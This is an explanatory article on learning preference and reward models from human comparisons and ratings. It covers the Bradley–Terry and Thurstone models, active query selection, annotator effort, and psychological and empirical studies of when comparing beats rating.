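# Active preference learning and the cost to annotators of comparing and rating

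## How a preference model is learned from people's answers

Preference learning estimates how much people value things from their answers to questions about particular options, such as photographs, exam essays, robot movements or chatbot replies. Researchers train a statistical model on the answers, then use it to predict what people would say about options they haven't been asked about. Answering takes time and attention, so much of the research concerns how to word the questions and which ones to ask.

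Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the chatbot produces two replies. Reply A lists four short steps. Reply B explains the chemistry of the stain at length and gives the same advice in its last paragraph. A researcher can show a person both replies together and ask which is better, and the person picks A. Or the researcher can show the replies one at a time and ask for a rating from 1 to 10, and the person gives A an 8 and B a 6. With either method, the researcher learns that the person prefers A. Rating takes two answers instead of one, but the researcher also learns how good the person thinks each reply is and how far apart they are, provided that an 8 means the same thing from one reply to the next and from one person to the next.

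An annotator is a person who answers questions, called queries, about their preferences. A query can ask for a comparison ("Which is better?") or an absolute rating, such as a mark from 1 to 10. Researchers assume that both kinds of answer reflect each option's utility, a number that represents how much the person values the option and that nobody can observe directly. A preference model estimates these utilities and uses them to predict people's preferences. Developers call it a reward model when they use it to train an AI system.

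Many real interfaces fall between pure comparison and pure rating. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) sort interfaces by how many options the annotator sees at once and by whether the answer is relative, absolute or a mixture. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, people compared two chatbot replies side by side and roughly rated the gap between them on a five-step scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

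### Turning choices into utilities

People who compare the same two things on different days do not always choose the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built his theory on this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each look at an option, he proposed, produces a momentary impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. The typical value plays the part of the utility. In the simplest version of the Thurstone model the impressions follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every option, and vary independently of each other. The chance of preferring A to B is then

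$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities, $\sigma$ is the spread of the impressions, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent impressions has twice the variance of a single impression.

The Bradley–Terry model keeps the idea and replaces the bell curve with a logistic function, which has nearly the same S shape:

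$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The formula has no $\sigma$ because it already fixes the unit of utility. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty arguments that lead to this formula and note that in practice it usually gives results very similar to Thurstone's.

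If reply A's utility is 1 higher than reply B's, the chance of preferring A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52%, which makes the pair a near tie. On Thurstone's scale, with $\sigma$ as the unit, 73% and 88% correspond to gaps of 0.87 and 1.67, so the larger gap is still almost double the smaller.

If a third reply, C, has a utility 1 below B's, the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that 88% of choices would go to A, even though nobody has compared A with C. Because the model can predict comparisons nobody has made, it can be learned from a fraction of all pairs. This relies on the strong assumption that each reply has a single utility. If people judge A against B on clarity but A against C on tone, their answers may not fit any set of utilities.

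Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. For chatbots, a neural network takes a request and a reply and outputs one number, the estimated utility. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scored the chosen reply 1 higher than the other reply, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. This procedure needs no absolute labels, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Ratings call for a different penalty, typically the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human one.

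A reply that has won every comparison has no finite utility estimate, because raising its utility always makes the data a little more probable. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however one divides the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that an annotator has at least once preferred to one in the other group. Small data sets often don't meet this condition, and a common remedy is to add a prior assumption that extreme utilities are unlikely.

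Both formulas contain only the difference $u_A - u_B$, so adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Thurstone picked one specimen as the origin. Comparing two excellent replies can give the same result as comparing two dreadful ones. If annotators compare only replies to the same request, a reward model's zero point can also shift from one request to the next. A reply about carpets may then score higher than a reply about tax law, but this need not mean that it is the better reply.

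Someone who wants to know whether the best option is good enough needs an outside anchor. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used ratings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting compared paintings and also rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers used the paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on to place the comparison-based utilities on the five-point scale. They did this with two estimation methods, whose scores differed by 0.16 of a point on average with the anchors and by 0.28 without them. Ratings do not have a firm zero point either. The specialists' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though part of that spread may reflect the paintings, since each panel of five judged a different set.

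Pooling many annotators' answers in one preference model also assumes that the annotators have roughly similar tastes. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe for a group judging handwriting, unless prejudice for or against some feature split the group. The assumption is less safe for chatbot replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that reasonable annotators can disagree and that some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Such habits also affect the fitted utilities.

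Thurstone had in mind things like handwriting samples, children's drawings and opinions on public questions. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic version to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, and the Elo ratings of chess players use a closely related model. In 2007 Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh had an algorithm choose which pairs to compare in a design tool, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. Most reward models for chatbots now use the Bradley–Terry formula.

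### The active loop

Random selection, which leaves the choice of queries to chance, wastes some of them. If annotators have already preferred A to B in 18 of 20 comparisons, a twenty-first adds little, while a pair that nobody has seen might add a lot. Active selection hands the choice of each query to an algorithm that uses the answers so far. The procedure is a loop:

1. Ask the annotator a query and record the answer.
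2. Update the preference model, meaning both the estimated utilities and the uncertainty around them.
3. Score the possible next queries by how useful an answer to each is likely to be.
4. Ask the query with the best score, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the money runs out, the annotator loses patience, or the result is good enough. In the interfaces that Ou and colleagues tested, the annotator can press a button to say that the result is good enough.

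Most of the design work goes into step 3. Queries are commonly scored by information gain, which is how much asking the query is expected to reduce uncertainty about the preference model. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches a version that favours pairs the model is unsure about but a person could answer clearly. The course material also states that well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%, but it cites no experiment for that figure. Any such claim should be measured against random selection, which means an active method has to reach the same accuracy with less effort.

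### What an answer costs the annotator

Annotator burden is the time and mental effort that answering takes, and the fatigue it causes. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a format that seems easy by one measure can seem demanding by another.

The simplest measure of annotators' effort is seconds per answer. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people judging picture captions. Rating how well one caption fitted its picture took 10.2 seconds on average, and choosing the better of two picture-caption pairs took 9.5. The difference was small, and three of the eight were slower at comparing. But annotators read two captions for each comparison and only one for each rating, so comparing took 4.7 seconds per caption, against 10.2 for rating. The per-caption figure is a better guide to how hard the decision is, because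 reading takes up much of the time in both formats.

Neither figure shows how many answers the model will need. The relevant measure is the total time annotators take to bring the model to a given accuracy, for example the hours of work before it predicts nine in ten new choices correctly. A set of 50 items needs 50 ratings from each annotator but contains 1,225 possible pairs. Zhao and colleagues had each specialist rate 50 paintings and compare 612 pairs of them. Across all the specialists, rating took about 7 hours and comparing about 108. The specialists' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. These are not times to equal accuracy, and 108 hours probably overstates what comparing requires, because when the researchers used an AI model in place of the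 specialists, its ranking settled well before 612 pairs.

Self-reported workload measures strain that completion time does not. It is usually measured with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people score a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, gave it to ten adults with paralysis who were setting preferences for an assistive robot. Participants took about four minutes to complete a preference questionnaire with absolute levels. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 queries, and participants had answered about 41 when the researchers stopped them at half an hour. Describing their wishes in their own words took about six minutes, and they rated it less burdensome than the comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX. This is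 evidence against comparing every pair, though the study did not test a method that selects only a few useful pairs.

People do not always prefer the faster format. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants finished comparison pages about six seconds sooner than rating pages, but only 56% preferred comparing, which the researchers could not distinguish from an even split. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), participants answered about 15 queries a minute when comparing pairs and 8 to 10 when ranking or grouping several options, but they most often named ranking as the format they wanted in a real tool.

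Dropout is the number of annotators who quit, and some studies also count those who stay but stop trying. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) looked for people who gave the same answer throughout. Two of seven did so when rating paintings and one of seven when comparing them. They describe this as a 50% lower rate of disengagement, but the difference is one person, and everyone did the ratings first.

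Inconsistent answers harm the model more than the annotator, although tired annotators may well give more of them. One way to measure inconsistency is to repeat a query later in the session or on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same reply on repeat in 68% of 75 comparisons; the figure was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". Not all of this inconsistency is carelessness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even an attentive annotator with an 80% chance of choosing one reply over the other gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time. Another way to measure inconsistency is to look for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Among Zhao and colleagues' specialists, cycles made up between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples. Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret, because it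 mixes error with real differences of taste.

Bethi and colleagues found the opposite pattern to Zhao and colleagues. Their participants took 10.7 seconds per answer when comparing and 27.3 seconds when rating. On abstract paintings, though, participants agreed with one another more when rating (correlations of 0.46 to 0.49) than when comparing (0.24 to 0.28). These agreement figures are very rough, because only five people remained in the analysis and each made only five comparisons of abstract paintings.

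## Why comparing is often easier than scoring, and when it is not

Psychologists have studied rating in its simplest form using tones, lines and tastes, which have known correct values, so researchers can count the mistakes. In an absolute identification experiment, a listener learns a set of tones that differ only in pitch and are numbered from lowest to highest. The experimenter then plays one tone at a time, the listener gives its number, and the experimenter reveals the correct one. The task resembles absolute rating because the listener judges a single quality on a fixed scale.

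Listeners who can easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart still cannot reliably identify each tone by number. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Irwin Pollack varied how many tones listeners had to identify. His listeners never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped.

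Psychologists express this limit in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, two bits among four, and each further bit doubles the number. A person with a limit of $b$ bits can therefore tell $2^b$ categories apart without error. Miller estimated the limit for Pollack's listeners at about 2.5 bits, or six pitches, however many tones they heard.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits from half a century of such experiments, most of them between 1.5 and 3.5 bits. Its figure for Pollack's data is 2.3 bits, slightly below Miller's.

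| What people judged | Limit in bits | Usable categories, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

A finer response scale does not raise the limit. In one experiment Miller reviewed, observers judged a position between two marks, and their answers conveyed about 3.25 bits whether they could give any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions used in the experiment. Psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected that finer categories add little, and Miller thought Pollack's results supported this, at least for pitch.

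These limits apply to things that vary in one respect. People recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once. When listeners rated tones on six properties, including pitch, loudness and duration, their six ratings together conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to tell about 150 tones apart, but averaged only 1.2 bits each. Chatbot replies and paintings also vary in many respects, but an overall rating combines the differences into one number, and none of these experiments measured how many levels of overall quality people can distinguish.

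People are far better at putting items in order than at identifying each one on its own. Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10, with 840 trials each. The students' answers conveyed between 1.26 and 1.52 bits on average, enough to distinguish fewer than three categories. Yet students gave a higher number to a tone that was lower than the one before, or the reverse, in only 1.2% of answers.

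### A model in which every judgement is relative

Stewart and colleagues explain the contrast by supposing that listeners do not consult a remembered scale at all. In their relative judgement model, a listener numbers a tone in five steps:

1. Perceive the difference between this tone and the previous one. Equal percentage changes in frequency count as equal differences.
2. Mix in traces of earlier differences, which grow weaker with age.
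3. Convert the result into a number of steps on the response scale.
4. Add those steps to the previous tone's number, which the listener knows from the feedback.
5. Pick an answer close to the total, with some random error. The error is larger when more answers are still possible.

If the previous tone was number 4 of 10 and the new one sounds higher, six answers are still possible. After tone number 6, only four are, so the error is smaller. As a formula,

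$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D_n + \alpha_1 D_{n-1} + \alpha_2 D_{n-2} + \dots}{\lambda} + \rho Z$$

Here $R_n$ is the answer before rounding, $F_{n-1}$ is the correct number of the previous tone, and $D_n$ is the difference between the current tone and the previous one. The weights $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ are below 1 and are smaller for older differences, $\lambda$ is the difference the listener treats as one step, $\rho$ is the number of answers still possible, and $Z$ is random error.

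The traces of earlier differences explain a pattern that Stewart and colleagues found throughout the literature, in which answers shift toward the previous stimulus (assimilation) and away from the one before it (contrast). Suppose a listener hears tones 2, 8 and 5, and adds a tenth of the earlier difference to the latest one. The true difference between the last two tones is −3. The earlier difference was +6, and a tenth of that is 0.6, so the listener perceives −2.4 and places the last tone at 5.6 instead of 5, which is closer to 8 and further from 2. A tenth is realistic, since the weight that best fitted the students' answers was 0.11.

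If raters of essays behave in the same way, a middling essay gets a slightly generous mark when it follows an excellent one. This could also happen if people judge each item against a remembered scale and the previous item biases them. Stewart and Chater tested that explanation in 2003 by playing sounds at eight loudnesses, either as pure tones or as hisses. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer. Listeners also became less accurate, as one would expect if they had been using the previous sound as a reference, whereas reducing a bias should have made them more accurate.

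### Scales that shift

A rating also depends on the whole set of items. In the mid-1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory, which describes ratings as a compromise between two habits. People divide the range between the worst and best items into equal parts, one for each category, and they also try to use every category equally often. In symbols,

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

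where $R$ is the item's position between the worst and best items, from 0 to 1, $F$ is the share of items that it beats, and $w$ is usually about 0.5.

A chatbot reply exactly halfway between the worst and the best has $R = 0.5$. If it beats 80% of the others in a batch of mostly poor replies, then $J = 0.65$, or 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. If it beats only 20% in a batch of mostly good replies, then $J = 0.35$, or 2.4. The rating falls by more than a point even though the reply and the two ends of the range are the same. Ratings from two batches are therefore hard to pool, even if the same person gave them. Direct comparison avoids this distortion because the annotator doesn't have to spread the replies across rating categories.

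Annotators also lack the correction that listeners get after every tone, because nobody can tell them the right rating for a reply. For experiments without feedback, Stewart and colleagues assume that listeners treat their own last answer as correct. An error then carries over into the next answer, where a new error adds to it, so the scale can drift during a session. In simulations with ten tones, removing the feedback cut the information that answers conveyed about the current tone from 1.23 to 0.73 bits and raised the influence of the previous answer from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. Experiments with real listeners have found the same shift toward the previous answer, but they do not establish how far an annotator's scale would drift over an afternoon of rating essays. Each comparison contains its own reference, so an error in one does not carry over in this way.

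### The dispute over a remembered scale

In *Purely relative models cannot provide a general account of absolute identification* (2009), Scott Brown, Marley, Dodds and Heathcote argued that people remember something about the scale itself. Without that memory, every rating would be a comparison with something the annotator had to recall. Their experiment used sets of three sounds, some evenly spaced and some not. With even spacing, a listener needs to learn only one step size, such as 3 decibels. With sounds at 54, 60 and 62 decibels, however, the gaps are 6 and 2 decibels. No single step size works, so the listener must remember something about where the sounds lie.

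Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, replied that a listener could instead learn a table that lists, for each previous label, which differences lead to which answer. Their model fitted the experiment almost as well as the rival model, with a typical error in the proportion of correct answers of 0.066, compared with 0.059 for the rival. They still call their model relative because the listener never connects a label directly with a loudness. Their opponents regard such a table as equivalent to a long-term memory of the scale.

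Some evidence points to a memory for absolute values. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, people's judgements leaned toward the previous day's scale. Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the relative account more directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*. They showed 16 students one line at a time, from a set of eight lengths, and asked by how many sizes it differed from the previous line. Even when the same line appeared twice running, only 35% of answers were correct, against 12.5% for guessing. Guest and colleagues concluded that people probably don't identify lines this way. But the result doesn't rule out the relative account, because the students had to state the difference explicitly and their feedback differed from that given in an ordinary identification task. Srivastava (2017) described the question as still open after three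 decades in *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*.

Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for annotation, because on either account people who rate a single item rely on a reference they can't see and remember only imprecisely. Guest and colleagues' result even strengthens the case for showing both items together, since it suggests that people quickly forget the previous one.

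### From accuracy to effort

The argument that comparing costs annotators less effort than rating needs four premises:

1. For most qualities, people have no precise and stable scale in memory.
2. To rate an item, they have to recall a reference, judge the item against it and turn the result into a number.
3. To compare two items in view, they only have to judge one against the other.
4. Leaving out the recall and the conversion to a number saves effort.

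The lack of a precise scale is well established for tones, where practice makes little difference. In one experiment with only six loudnesses, 12,000 trials and cash incentives improved performance by 8.5%. Robert Nosofsky practised for days in a soundproof booth and barely improved. Practice helped more with line lengths. In *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009) trained people on 30 lengths over ten sessions. Those who had two attempts at each line gained 0.84 bits, which multiplies the number of usable categories by about 1.8, and they were still improving when training ended. Experienced examiners or radiologists may likewise have better scales than novices, although these learners, unlike most annotators, were told the right answer every time.

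The premise about comparing is the weakest, because annotators rarely judge anything as simple as two tones. To compare chatbot replies, they have to read two instead of one. If the replies are too different to compare point by point, an annotator may form an overall impression of each and then compare the impressions, which amounts to rating both replies without assigning numbers.

Identification experiments mostly measure accuracy rather than effort, and accuracy can change independently of the time an answer takes. Adelman and Stewart analysed response times from the students' tone experiment and found that answers were slightly more accurate, but slower, when the tones were widely spaced than when they were narrowly spaced. Guest and colleagues also had students match a target line to one of eight lines on the screen. The students were more accurate, but considerably slower, than when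 they numbered lines from memory. Seeing the reference lines helped them answer correctly but gave them more to look at. The time per answer in real annotation tasks is a more direct test of effort.

An easier answer may also convey less information. A choice between two items conveys at most one bit, while the students conveyed 1.26 to 1.52 bits with each tone they numbered, and Pollack's listeners conveyed more. Comparing could therefore take longer overall, even if every query is easier.

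*Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) provides evidence closer to preferences. It reports simulations and experiments in which more people favoured the better option when they chose between options than when they rated them. The paper's explanation is that choices respond more strongly to differences in utility and that ratings sometimes contain more noise. The size of the effect depended on how fine the rating scale was, how much the options differed in utility, and whether people saw them together or separately. These results support comparing as a way to find out which option people prefer, but again they do not show whether comparing takes less effort.

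### What makes a comparison hard

The simplest cause of difficulty is a near tie. Even when comparing digits, people do worse with close numbers, such as 2 and 3, than with numbers far apart, such as 2 and 8. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed this in a 1967 study, recounted in the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*. When two items are nearly tied in quality, the annotator may deliberate for a long time and then give a nearly random answer. Some selection algorithms therefore avoid such pairs, although an algorithm that selects only for uncertainty can end up favoring them.

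Two options can also be hard to compare, even when one is clearly better overall, if each has advantages the other lacks. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) illustrates this with phone plans. One plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. A second, at $11 and $3.45, is obviously better for almost anyone. A third costs $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte, and to compare it with the first, customers have to know whether they use more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month.

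Shubatt and Yang measure this difficulty with a ratio. The numerator is the difference in total value between the two options. The denominator adds up the differences on each feature, ignoring which option they favour:

$$\text{ease ratio} = \frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k(x_k-y_k)|}$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the options' scores on feature $k$, $\beta_k$ is that feature's weight, and $U$ is the weighted total. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature and better on some, and it approaches 0 when each option has large advantages that almost cancel out.

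Suppose two chatbot replies are scored on accuracy, clarity and tone, all equally important. Reply X scores 10, 7 and 9, and reply Y scores 3, 15 and 5. The totals are 26 and 23, so X is better by 3. The replies differ by 7, 8 and 4 on the three features, which adds up to 19, so the ratio of the difference in totals to the sum of the feature differences is 3/19, or 0.16. If X instead scored 3, 14 and 9, its total would still be 26, but it would differ from Y by only 0, 1 and 4, and the ratio would rise to 3/5, or 0.6. The annotator could then ignore accuracy, where the replies are equal, and would only have to weigh a small loss of clarity against a larger gain in tone.

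The Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs the same probability, because the difference in utility is 3 in each. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest this is wrong. In one, people chose between goods whose features had values set by the experimenters, so each choice had a correct answer. Errors were more than four times as common for pairs with the lowest ratios as for pairs with the highest. On low-ratio pairs, people were also less sure of their choices and contradicted themselves more often when a pair was repeated. A preference model that doesn't account for this will tend to underestimate differences in utility when the trade-off is difficult.

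Adding a third option to the screen can also distort choices. Suppose X and Y are hard to compare, and the third option is plainly worse than Y but hard to compare with X. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that people will lean toward Y, because they know it beats something and don't know that about X. Marketing researchers have long known this as the decoy effect, and it is a reason to be cautious about interfaces that show several options together.

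### Choices that go round in a circle

Difficult comparisons can produce intransitive choices, or cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A). Random error alone will produce some of them, even when the underlying utilities are consistent. If the utilities of A, B and C are spaced 1 apart, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, an annotator who answers the three queries independently will produce a cycle in about 13% of cases. With three exact ties, the figure is 25%. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates among painting specialists, at most 4.5%, which suggests that most of their triples had wider gaps in utility.

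Other cycles come from the way people handle trade-offs. An annotator might pick the more accurate reply unless the accuracy scores are within one point, and then pick the clearer one. Suppose reply A scores 7 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, B scores 6 and 5, and C scores 5 and 7. The annotator prefers B to A and C to B because they are clearer, but prefers A to C because A is two points more accurate. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people choose between gambles in much this way. Repeating the queries does not help, since the annotator gives the same three answers each time and no set of utilities fits them.

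Shubatt and Yang's theory allows the first kind of cycle and excludes the second. It assumes that if people mostly choose A over B and mostly choose B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as they make the less frequent of those two choices. Average preferences then never form a cycle. The assumption is weaker than Bradley–Terry's because a pair's difficulty can depend on how its good and bad points are distributed.

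### Material that does not fit in view

The advantage of comparing depends on having both items available at once. Annotators have to listen to recordings one at a time, and by the end of a second long essay they are relying partly on memory of the first. Stewart and colleagues review research on tones showing that memory for pitch fades rapidly and that hearing a similar tone in between disrupts it further. Readers probably remember the gist of an essay much better than listeners remember a pitch, but an annotator who wants to check a detail still has to reread, perhaps several times if the two essays cover their points in a different order. An annotator who is rating essays can finish with one before starting the next.

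### When the two formats measure different things

Comparing and rating can also disagree for reasons unrelated to error. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, and others saw and priced only one. Those who saw only one offered more on average for the intact dictionary, but those who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

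Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) attributes this to most people having no idea how many words a good dictionary contains. They can judge a torn cover on its own, but they need a second dictionary to judge the number of entries. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in a review of many such experiments, call judging options side by side joint evaluation and judging each alone separate evaluation. The factual accuracy of chatbot replies may also be hard to judge in isolation. An annotator may miss a wrong date in a single confident reply, but a second reply with a different date gives them a reason to check.

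The students stated prices in both conditions, so the reversal came from what they saw, not from the form of the answer. A comparison always involves joint evaluation, while a rating can involve joint or separate evaluation. Showing several replies on one page, with a rating scale under each, removes much of this difference between the formats.

Judging options together is sometimes clearly better than judging them separately. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away, the larger set is worth at least as much. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found a similar pattern in four studies. People tended to average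 the good points of a single package, so a mildly impressive job on a CV full of very impressive ones lowered their opinion. When they saw two packages together, they tended to add the good points up. If annotators do the same with chatbot replies, an extra paragraph of mediocre advice could lower a reply's rating but still help it win a comparison.

The form of the answer can cause reversals too. Most people offered a choice between a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50 take the safer gamble, yet they put a higher price on the riskier one. Shubatt and Yang argue that pricing a gamble means comparing it with sums of money, and that people who find this hard name prices closer to the middle of the available range, which is high for a gamble that might pay $23.50. When Shubatt and Yang instead asked people to name an equally attractive chance of winning a fixed prize, the inconsistency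 with their choices disappeared. On this account, rating an item also means comparing it with the points of a scale, and items that are hard to match to the scale will tend to get middling scores.

Whether comparisons or ratings are more valid depends on what the preference model is for. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot wants to know which gives better answers, and joint evaluation brings out differences that people would otherwise miss. But a chatbot user normally sees only one reply to a question. If the aim is to predict how satisfied that user will be, rating the reply on its own is closer to their situation, even though they might have preferred another reply if they had seen both.

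## Time and error per answer in direct tests

Several research teams have timed people and counted their mistakes as they compared or rated the same material. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) covered the most varied set, seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to rate or compare, with about 50 in each group. Everyone earned a flat 20 cents per task, which gave them a reason to hurry in either format.

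In five of the tasks, workers who rated items gave a number for the share of a box that a circle filled, the age of a person in a photograph, the distance between two American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, or the frequency of a piano note. In the other two, they rated advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of pictures to the search term "Internet". Workers who compared saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value.

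The researchers turned the ratings into orderings so they could count errors the same way for both formats. If a worker gave one circle 20% and the next 30%, that counted as choosing the second, and a tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Random choices would give an error rate of about 50%.

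*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) contains revised results, which the table below uses. The number of items comes from the 2014 paper. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Items | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time comparing | Time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
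| City distances | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The revision matters most for city distances. In 2014 the researchers reported that rating distances produced 46% error, little better than guessing, and took 305 seconds. The revised figures are 20% and 144 seconds. The 2014 time for comparing misspelled paragraphs was also 144 seconds and is now 316, so some entries in the first table may have been in the wrong place. For taglines, comparing had a small advantage over rating in 2014 (29% disagreement against 31%) but has a small disadvantage in the revised table.

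Comparing was more accurate than rating in six of the seven tasks, but the gain was clear only for circles and piano notes. With about 50 workers in each format, a difference of two to four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Why orderings taken from ratings contain more errors

Ratings don't necessarily do at least as well as comparisons, even though a set of ratings already contains an ordering. According to the data processing inequality from information theory, processing data can't add information to it, so an ordering derived from ratings can't contain more information than the ratings. But this applies to people's direct comparisons only if they compare two circles by silently putting a number on each and then subtracting.

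Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by first rating each one. A worker who looks at two circles together can see which fills more of its box without estimating either percentage. A worker who rates them has to make two estimates, each with its own error, and the errors can reverse the order. If the true areas are 28% and 32%, overestimating the first by three points and underestimating the second by three reverses them. Rounding also causes errors, because a worker who answers in steps of ten will probably give both circles 30%, and a tie counts as half an error. This fits the psychologists' finding that people are far better at ordering tones than at assigning numbers to them.

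### How many answers the times cover

The times in the table are for whole tasks, and Shah and colleagues list the number of items in each task but not the number of pairs, so the time per comparison can't be calculated. For example, workers took 185 seconds to rate 20 search results, or about 9 seconds each, and 105 seconds to compare them. If each result appeared in only one pair, workers made 10 comparisons at 10.5 seconds each, and comparing was slightly slower per answer than rating. If they made 20 comparisons, each took about 5 seconds, and comparing was almost twice as fast.

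If the first assumption held for every task, comparing would be slower per answer in five of the seven. The experiments show only that workers finished the comparison version of every task sooner, saving between 27% of the time (taglines) and 56% (ages). They don't prove that a comparison takes half as long as a rating, because that claim assumes a number of pairs that the researchers did not report.

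### Search results

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *Here or There* by timing each answer. Their six assessors were Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages. They judged about 12 pages for each of 51 real search queries. For every query, two assessors graded pages on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", two chose the better page of each pair, and two made the same choice but could also say that one page was "definitely" better. Assessors comparing pages could not call two pages equal, but they could mark a page as bad and remove it from further comparisons.

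The median rating took 6.33 seconds and the median comparison 2.87. All six assessors were faster at comparing, by between 35% and 67%.

Part of this advantage comes from reading less. After each choice, the preferred page stayed on the screen and a new one appeared beside it, so the assessor usually had only one page to read. In later comparisons, the assessor had already seen both pages. To check for this effect, the researchers looked only at answers given when a page first appeared, and comparing was still faster, at 3.89 seconds against 6.33 for rating. This check is incomplete because, with 12 pages, about ten of the eleven comparisons that introduce a new page pair it with one the assessor has already read. The experiment shows that comparing a new page with a familiar one is faster than rating a new page, but it is much weaker evidence about comparing two unfamiliar pages.

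The assessors also agreed more when comparing pages than when rating them. When one preferred a page, the other assessor for that query made the same choice about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% for preferences worked out from ratings. The rating scale was a source of disagreement. If one assessor graded a page "Good", the other gave it the same grade only 29% of the time and was more likely to call it "Fair".

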